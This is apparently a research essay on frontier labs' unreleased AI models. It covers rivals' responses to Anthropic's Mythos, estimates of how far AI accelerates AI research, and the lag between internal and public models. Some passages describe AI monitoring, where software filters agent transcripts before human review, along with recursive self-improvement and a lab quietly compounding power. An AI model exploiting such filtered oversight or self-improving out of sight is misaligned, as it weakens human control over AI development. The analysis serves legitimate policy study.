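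On May 7, two weeks after releasing its next main model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI also announced a more permissive version of it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced this version as a limited preview. Only defenders responsible for critical infrastructure could apply, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the initiative as a response to Anthropic's and notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, restricted access to selected organisations.

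GPT-5.5 itself can't have been a response to the leak, because it came out only four weeks later, too soon for a full training cycle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong model" internally*, OpenAI had already finished pre-training it under the code name "Spud" when Altman told staff in a memo to expect a "very strong model" within a few weeks. The company also shut down its video app Sora to free up computing power for Spud and other projects. Rumors about Mythos could have reached OpenAI before the leak and affected the last stages of this work, but there is no public evidence that they did.

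When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. OpenAI came close in about two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had completed before Mythos. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) gives the results. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) compares the two companies' published scores, and *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (Axios, 2026) reports on an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

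| Test | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated network attack, completed runs | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws), April | Mythos Preview: 83% | GPT-5.5: 81.8% |
| CyberGym, June | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | Mythos Preview: 77.8% | GPT-5.5: 58.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), without tools | Mythos Preview: 56.8% | GPT-5.5: 41.4% |

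On the two cybersecurity tests, the models were nearly level from the start. A difference of one run in ten is too small to mean much, and GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a separate set of shorter hacking exercises. But Mythos was far ahead in programming and general knowledge. Buntz warns that such comparisons are imprecise because the companies don't always test in the same way.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a larger gap between the models than the two benchmarks in the table suggest. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Allowing for its slightly later release, GPT-5.5 was still about four months behind Mythos. So OpenAI matched Mythos in two weeks, in eleven weeks or not until later, depending on the test. Whichever test is used, Anthropic's partners did not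 get the head start over other labs that the company's estimate had led them to expect.

#### Google and the Chinese labs

Google mostly repackaged an existing tool. At its annual conference in May, it invited selected experts to test the programming interface for CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and fixes security flaws. *Google wants to compete with anthropics mythos* notes that CodeMender had debuted the previous October, and that the changes were wider access and new marketing.

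Google at first resisted making a specialised security model. After Anthropic launched Glasswing, Google executives argued that organisations should build strong general-purpose models into their own security systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. A few months later Google introduced a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which OODA Loop describes as a cheaper alternative to models like Mythos, available first to governments and trusted partners. By then all three companies were offering their strongest security tools only to selected users, which may be Mythos's clearest effect on its rivals.

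Claude models are not officially available in China, but researchers there follow them closely. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected early reactions from Chinese analysts, including their views on what Mythos implied for Chinese labs' business models. In June the security company 360 presented two AI tools as a homegrown rival to Mythos. According to Quartz (2026), 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". He also compared AI that finds vulnerabilities to nuclear weapons, which he believes have prevented nuclear war because both sides had them.

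The Decoder notes that nobody could verify what 360's tools could do, because the company had published no independent tests. Zhou's speech is better evidence of motives than of capabilities. He treated an American model that almost nobody in China could use as a reason for China to build its own, the reaction that critics of secret or restricted models worry about. Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, estimated at about the same time that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. In April, the security executive Alex Stamos had suggested that defenders had less time, saying in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models were about six months behind.

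Chinese labs were improving quickly in any case. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which software developers described as nearly as good as the top American models and cheaper, according to Fortune (2026). To release it in June, Z.ai must have planned it well before April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused similar excitement in July, though one analyst called the response an overreaction. An announcement that a larger model had worked could have affected the next generation, but so could the labs' ordinary ambition to catch up.

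#### When the public got a model of this class

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, on June 9, 2026, 15 weeks after its staff started using Mythos Preview and nine weeks after it officially announced that model. On the same day, it gave vetted partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at the company, said Anthropic now had more confidence in its safeguards (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for such a release. The company had also just filed confidentially to go public, so safety was probably not its only consideration.

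The public got less than the partners had. When someone asked Fable 5 about a high-risk subject such as cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, so the released frontier moved much less in the area that had made Mythos famous than the release date suggests. It moved back three days later, on June 12, when the US government applied export controls to both models and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access on July 1.

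In late June, the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* counted Mythos as still unreleased after four months and argued that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. It conceded that release helps competitors, who can use a public model in their own research or distil it.

Fable 5 barely advanced the released frontier on a general measure of capability. ProPakistani reported that it scored 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic had described Mythos as a "step change" in March, but a competitor had nearly caught up by the time the public could use a model of that class.

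### What the rumours changed

| Case | What rivals heard | Effect on products | Effect on research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | That a competitor had a chatbot | Probably brought ChatGPT's launch forward | None before the launch |
| o1 | That OpenAI had a breakthrough in mathematics | None visible before release | Unclear before release, large afterwards |
| Mythos | Detailed claims in a leaked draft, then an official announcement | New security models and restricted access within weeks | None on GPT-5.5, unknown for later models |

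Rivals seem to respond to a rumour most easily when they have a product nearly ready. OpenAI could launch ChatGPT in two weeks because the chatbot already existed, and it could answer Mythos in one week because it only had to adjust GPT-5.4. When competitors heard about Q*, they apparently had no reasoning model to release. They would have had to start a research programme based on a few news stories, so they understandably waited for better evidence.

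This casts doubt, at least for o1, on the common claim that knowing something is possible is most of the secret. Rivals had the news for ten months and then the product for another two to six months before they released their own models. The claim may still hold for more specific news. If OpenAI had published o1's test scores in November 2023 without releasing the model, competitors might have believed in it much sooner. Anthropic did almost exactly that with Mythos, but OpenAI was already so close to a comparable model that we can't infer much from its speed about how much the scores helped.

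The companies also misjudged one another. OpenAI seems to have overestimated its rivals twice, when it feared an imminent launch by Anthropic in 2022 and when it assumed in 2024 that others understood reasoning models. Anthropic underestimated its rivals in 2026, when it expected a lead of at least six months in cybersecurity. A secret model can therefore speed up a rival that thinks the model is closer to release than it is, and the developer may not notice because it is also guessing at its rivals' progress.

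All of this rests on three cases that people remember because the models became famous, so they are not a fair sample. If a company trained a strong model in 2024 and no word of it got out, it would not appear here, and leaving out such models makes leaks look more inevitable than they are. The many rumours that competitors heard and ignored are also missing, so this sample overstates how much leaks influence competitors.

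The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a rumour. The first rumour spread privately, the second appeared in the press, and the third was followed by an official announcement in less than two weeks. The labs were much richer in 2026 than in 2022 and could react faster to anything. There is no way to find out what OpenAI would have done if it had heard nothing about Claude, or what DeepSeek would have done if it had heard nothing about o1.

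Research responses are especially hard to date. A lab that decided in April 2026 to train a larger model because of Mythos might not have released it until the autumn or later. By then, the model would have looked like one the lab had planned before it heard of Mythos.

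## Using an unreleased model to speed up AI research

A company can benefit from an unreleased model even if no rival hears of it, because its staff can use the model to build the next one. The model writes code for training runs, launches experiments and reads the results, produces training data, and grades the answers of other models. If this speeds up the work, the next model arrives sooner. That model should be better at the same tasks, so its successor may arrive sooner still.

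Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, and with enough computing power, this leads to a system that designs and builds its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

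Developers can use an early snapshot of a model to help finish that model. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex, and Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development.

An unreleased model can advance the frontier of existing models twice, first when the company finishes it and again when it helps the company build a better successor sooner.

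### Private teacher models

A developer can also use a strong private model to improve the products it sells, by distilling it into a cheaper model. The private model (the teacher) answers a large number of questions, and the developer trains the cheaper model (the student) on the good answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student is usually weaker than the teacher, but releasing it still raises the released frontier if it is better than every model the public could use before.

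Reasoning models are especially good at producing training data for other models. A developer can have one attempt a hard mathematics problem hundreds of times, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The next model may then quickly solve some problems that the first model solved only after a long search. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. There is no equally easy way to check an argument about economic history, so the next model is more likely to learn the first model's mistakes there.

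Developers also have a financial reason to keep the teacher private. Running a very large model for millions of customers is expensive, but making training data requires running it only a limited number of times. A participant quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), another version of their interview study, expected labs to hold back their base models partly for this reason.

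Outsiders can rarely tell whether a public model was distilled from an unreleased one, meaning trained on its outputs. In early 2025 some people suspected that Anthropic was withholding a large Opus model and distilling it into Sonnet, the smaller and cheaper model it sold. Dario Amodei denied that a larger model had been used in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal and public models belong to the same family, and whether one is a distilled version of another. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

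### How much a partial speed-up is worth

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes at the old speed. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) years for the unchanged part and f/s years for the faster part, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a model makes half the work four times as fast, a one-year project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 years, and research runs 1.6 times as fast. In four months of internal use, the lab makes 6.4 months of progress, 2.4 more than it would have made without the model.

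| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Four times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

If the model did half the work instantly, research would only double in speed. Beyond a certain point, a lab gains more by extending AI to new parts of the work than by making the same parts even faster.

Computing power is probably the hardest limit to remove. A model may propose ten times as many experiments, but the company doesn't get ten times as many chips to run them on. Some experiments also take a fixed time. Pre-training a large model takes weeks or months, and researchers have to wait for it to end before they can study the finished model.

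People also have to decide which code and results to trust, and they can save time by letting AI systems do most of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. This keeps human review from slowing the research, but the company then depends on the software to identify the transcripts that matter.

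The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that a lab keeps doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, researchers can write more of it and use it to get more out of each experiment. Economists often model such substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and all other work have equal weight, four times as much code gives 4^0.5 = 2 times as much research, compared with 1.6 under Amdahl's law. Unlike Amdahl's law, the Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling, so the gap between the two estimates grows as AI gets faster.

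Ryan Greenblatt applied a function of this kind to a whole lab in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026:

pace of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and the lab had no more chips, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the other third to larger training runs, which the staff's speed does not affect. Overall progress would then be just over 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

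The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

### Anthropic's own figures

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity, and the mean answer was about fourfold. The company still concluded that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. It found that AI helped more with engineering than with research judgement, and estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it saw.

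Greenblatt doubted both numbers. His best guess was that AI help was worth as much as making staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by his formula speeds up overall progress by only a fifth. But he thought that doubling the pace of progress would require the equivalent of making staff about 5.3 times as fast, far less than the 40 times that Anthropic's estimate implied. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "productivity" means. For example, an employee may use AI to finish a four-hour task in one hour, but only do the task because AI made it so quick. The employee did that task four times as fast, but the company gained less than three hours of useful work.

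Staff may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. Surveys generally show larger gains than field experiments, as METR (2026) noted in a study of its own. Anthropic later described a March poll of 130 research staff in which the typical answer was a fourfold gain, and thought the true gain was lower.

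Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude's share was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

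In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated how an eightfold increase in code output would affect research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and nothing else has become faster, the Cobb-Douglas function gives the same effect as every researcher working 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as fast. If AI speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

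Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial, however, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also write many minor tools they would never have written by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues gave these problems more weight and doubted the conclusion. By the same formula, the later 45-fold increase would mean researchers had become 6.7 times as fast. That may be partly true, but the average line may also have become worth much less, and counting lines can't separate the two effects.

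Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, instead measures AI's contribution by task. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude graders then rated each kind on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

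IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, the level just below full autonomy, means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude models also graded the work, so the grades may be too generous. But if Anthropic graded both months the same way, generous grading alone would not explain such a steep rise.

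Research judgement has improved more slowly. In an internal experiment, Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Comparable figures for other companies are hard to find. Stix and colleagues cite Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, but that figure dates from 2024. OpenAI's statement about Codex shows that the company uses its models in its research, but not how much of the research they do.

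### METR's outside measurement

METR made the most thorough outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results.

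METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

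The researchers guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

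The estimate still has serious weaknesses. It covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are getting too easy for its best models. METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems, and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence behind the 80%. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion more hesitantly. In its public risk report that August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks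 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so the lab must be finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments need labour and computing power equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the speed-up in labour is around tenfold today. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models.

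The published estimates measure different things, so a larger number does not necessarily mean faster progress:

| Date in 2026 | Source | What the number measures | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity with Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| April | Redwood Research | Speed of staff | About 1.55 |
| July | METR (Kwa) | Speed of researchers, from coding tools alone | 2.3 to 2.9 |
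| August | Anthropic, private report | Overall progress | Just under 2 |
| November | METR | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 |
| November | Cotra | Speed of staff needed to double progress | About 10 |

Greenblatt and Cotra use similar models, but Greenblatt estimated the effect of Mythos Preview in April, and Cotra estimated the effect of its successors seven months later. Either AI became much more useful in that time or one of the estimates is badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and that METR's own team was surprised by the result.

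### How much of the gain comes from keeping a model private

A lab can speed up its research with any company's public models, and it can keep using its own best model after releasing it. The code counts and METR's estimate compare the present with a time when AI helped much less, so they include help that every lab can buy and overstate what a lab gains from keeping a model private.

The private gain is the difference between a lab's pace with its secret model and its pace with the best public one. Suppose that the public model makes half of the research 2.5 times as fast, and that the secret model makes it four times as fast:

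With the public model: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2.5) = 1.43

With the secret model: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

Over four months, the lab makes 5.7 months of progress with the public model and 6.4 with the unreleased one. Only 0.7 of the 2.4 extra months come from having a model that nobody else has.

Anthropic's code output allows a rough check. According to Kwa's note, output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview arrived. By the square-root formula, researchers went from 1.6 to 2.4 times their old speed, making them about 1.5 times as fast as with earlier models. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress became about 1.2 times as fast. This probably overstates the unreleased model's effect, because most staff had it for only the last five weeks of the quarter and were also getting better at using AI.

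A company also has the advantage of running its models with more computing power than ordinary users do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much. This advantage doesn't depend on keeping a model unreleased, although serving a popular model takes up chips that could be used for research. Participants mentioned this trade-off in ten of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research work worth $1 million in salaries.

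Participants in 12 of the interviews pointed out that withholding a model also stops competitors from using it in their own research. If Lab A released its model, Lab B could work 1.6 times as fast too. Lab A would lose its advantage, but the field would speed up. Keeping the model secret therefore does more to widen Lab A's lead than to speed up Lab A's own work. This is one reason some people want companies to release a model before using it for research.

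### Whether a leader can compound its lead out of sight

Stix and colleagues worry that this margin could keep growing in a "winner takes all" dynamic. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company. The company with the best model can automate the most of their work, so it builds the next model faster and can then automate even more. The leader would also have a growing incentive to stop selling its best models. Outsiders might then not notice how much power it had accumulated until it could disrupt democratic institutions.

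In an invented case with the same two labs, Lab A makes a new secret model every four months and uses each one to build its successor. Lab B has only public models and stays at 1.43 times the old pace.

| Lab A's months | Share of work sped up | How many times as fast | Overall pace | Months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 50% | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 5–8 | 60% | 6 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 9–12 | 70% | 10 | 2.7 | 10.8 |

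After a year, Lab A has made 25.2 months of progress and Lab B has made 17.1, so Lab A has gained about eight months on Lab B. If Lab A's first model had never led to a better one, Lab A would have gained only two months. Most of the gain comes from the rising share of work that AI can do, and no company can be sure of that rise in advance.

Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that such a lead would keep growing. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab whose staff are four times as fast but which has half its rival's chips does research 4^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 = 1.57 times as fast as the rival did before public models sped up its staff. If those models make the rival's staff 2.5 times as fast, the rival does research 1.66 times as fast as before with its full supply of chips, and stays slightly ahead. Mertens and colleagues' earlier finding that training computation explained most of the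 performance of leading models also supports this doubt.

A company that sells nothing also has to get the money for chips from investors. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a loop in which more revenue from customers buys more computing power. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies he examined grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Financial pressure came up in ten of the interviews as a reason to release research-capable models. A company could escape this problem by selling models distilled from its unreleased model, but a rival with more customers might still outspend it.

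Diminishing returns would also slow the loop. As Cotra explains, a lab that progresses twice as fast uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast. It therefore needs more and more help from AI to maintain the new pace, and far more to keep accelerating as Lab A does in the table.

METR's findings make it hard to argue that computing power already strictly limits progress. If it did, faster researchers could not have doubled the pace without faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis. Computing power could still become the bottleneck later, especially if a lab automates nearly all of its other work.

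Some evidence also suggests that a company's AI progress can accelerate without the public seeing it. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. The newest internal models rule out that interpretation, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

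## How far internal models are ahead of public ones

METR could compare Anthropic's newest internal models with its public ones because the company gave it access. Other outsiders have to estimate how far internal models are ahead from dates, published results, and what companies and their staff choose to say. These estimates range from one to ten months, partly because people use different events as the start and end of the gap.

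### Counting the months

The obvious way to measure the lead is to count the months from when a company first had a model to when the public could use it. Companies rarely publish the first date, so outsiders count from the earliest event they know about.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Claude | Anthropic trains the first version, spring 2022 | Anthropic has begun to deploy it, March 2023 | About 10 |
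| GPT-4 | Pre-training ends, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 |
| o1 | Press reports about Q*, November 2023 | Release of the preview, September 2024 | About 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, by Dario Amodei's account | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 |
| o3 | OpenAI publishes test results, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | About 4 |
| Mythos Preview | Staff start using an early version, February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | 3.5 |
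| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI shows it to customers, early August 2026 | Release begins, September 2026 | About 1 |

Shlegeris's figures for GPT-4 and o1 are probably both too long. The seven months for GPT-4 are measured from the end of pre-training, but OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before release, so most of that time went into finishing the model. The figure for o1 is measured from a rumour about Q*, which may have been an early prototype. OpenAI may not have had anything as good as o1 until well into 2024.

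The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a single sentence Amodei wrote in January 2025, which said Anthropic had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, about seven months and three months before he wrote. It had kept the model internal for two to five months if he meant the first release, or six to nine months if he meant the second. He also didn't say whether "trained" meant the end of pre-training or the end of all training.

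The gap for o3, the successor to o1, starts on December 20, 2024, which Epoch AI lists as the model's publication date. This count is more likely to be too short than too long, because OpenAI must have had a working version before it could test one. However, the version it released in April 2025 was not necessarily the one it had tested in December.

The count for Astra is even more likely to be too short. *OpenAI押注Astra*, 董's Chinese summary of reporting by TIME, says that Sam Altman showed the model to important business customers in early August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model's release on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying users. Companies don't usually demonstrate a model to important customers as soon as it works, so OpenAI had probably had Astra for some time before Altman showed it.

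The end date can matter as much as the start date. The gap for Mythos is three and a half months if it ends with the release of Fable 5, but a little over four if it ends when Anthropic restored access after the suspension. Some people don't count Fable 5 at all. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, still called Mythos unreleased on July 29, after five months. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, which is a good reason to end the count in June. Green's view is more accurate for cybersecurity, though, because Fable 5 usually passed cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

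The listed delays have shrunk from between seven and ten months for the early models to between one and four for the recent ones. Part of this drop comes from how the delays were counted, since the early counts mostly start with training or a rumour and the later ones with staff use, test results or a demonstration. The list also leaves out models that are still secret, because nobody can calculate a delay without a release date, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing.

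### What companies and their staff say

People who work with an internal model know much more about it than anyone estimating its lead in months. More than two dozen sources told Mills in November 2026 about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. That many sources are hard to dismiss, but "far more powerful" is vague. It might mean that a model solves much harder mathematics problems or that it finishes a week's programming without help. Alarmed employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

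Executives also have commercial reasons to describe their internal models. In August 2026 Altman predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would be willing to call artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. At the time, OpenAI was trying to win back business customers from Anthropic, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Neither remark can be used to estimate how many months OpenAI's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

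OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a more useful description. He said Astra could take a research paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment in OpenAI's own code and return the results, which used to take a researcher a week. An outsider could in principle check this claim after the release, though not with OpenAI's code.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it called the model the most capable it had ever "broadly deployed". Two months later, it described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Both descriptions would be accurate if OpenAI had a stronger model that it used only internally, but also if it didn't and its lawyers were just being careful.

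Official reports are more precise, but they go out of date. Anthropic, whose August 2026 risk report revealed Model 2, had published its February report on the day its staff began using Mythos Preview, so the February report did not cover the company's best model for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, appeared on September 1, two days before the release. OpenAI had said earlier that Astra might reach that level, but an announcement so close to release gives outsiders little idea of how long the company had had the capability.

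A gap between releases can mean that a company is withholding a model or that it doesn't have a new one yet. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models a month later. When neither had released another frontier model by late August, 爱范儿 wrote that the big AI companies had started hiding things. OpenAI was holding Astra back until it passed new safety checks. But the company had also paused the training of a stronger model, and Altman admitted that its pre-training research was behind where he had wanted it to be.

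### What inside access is worth

Shlegeris estimates that working inside a leading AI company gives a person about 2.5 months of foresight, a measure that avoids the problem of dates. Employees of AI companies gave similar answers when Shlegeris asked them.

This 2.5-month estimate is shorter than most of the delays in the table. Outsiders learn a lot before release from rumours and published test results, and an employee sees the secrets of only one company. The estimate also covers much more than capabilities. Shlegeris thinks the most important private information is about how companies train their models to behave safely, and that technical advances have mattered least. So a company's best model could be four months ahead of public models while a job there gave only 2.5 months of foresight.

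Competition keeps the gap between internal and public models small. Shlegeris argues that companies now release models fairly quickly after training and testing them, and that OpenAI, whose lead has shrunk since ChatGPT, probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. The gap could widen if one company got far ahead of the others, for example because its AI was speeding up its research. That company would have less reason to release models quickly, and could use its best models for research while selling weaker ones.

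The argument is plausible, but Mythos doesn't fit it well. When Shlegeris published it in May 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos even though OpenAI was selling a close rival. Concern about misuse can evidently delay a release in a tight race, at least for a few months. Outsiders did have Anthropic's test results by then, which Shlegeris gives as part of the reason they weren't further behind.

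### From months to capability

How many points a delay is worth depends on how fast models improve:

gap in points ≈ (points gained per year) × (delay in months) / 12

Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index. At that pace, a four-month release delay puts internal models 4.7 points ahead of public ones. If progress becomes twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 9.3 points.

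| Delay | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 months | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 16.3 |

GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index, and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months later, scores 158.2, a difference of 8.2 points. At the old pace, a four-month delay puts the public 4.7 points behind, a little over half that difference. At double the pace, the gap grows to more than 8.2 points, though the delay is still four months. To keep the gap at 4.7 points, the company would have to cut its delay to two months.

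The capability gap between internal and public models can grow even when the delay before release shrinks. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, so by this rough measure the seven months between GPT-4's pre-training and its release correspond to 3.5 points. The delay for Mythos was half as long, at three and a half months, but at 14 points a year it corresponds to about 4 points.

Nobody knows whether the whole field has doubled its pace. METR's lower estimate, based on all developers, is 1.4 times the earlier pace. At that rate, a four-month delay would equal 6.5 points.

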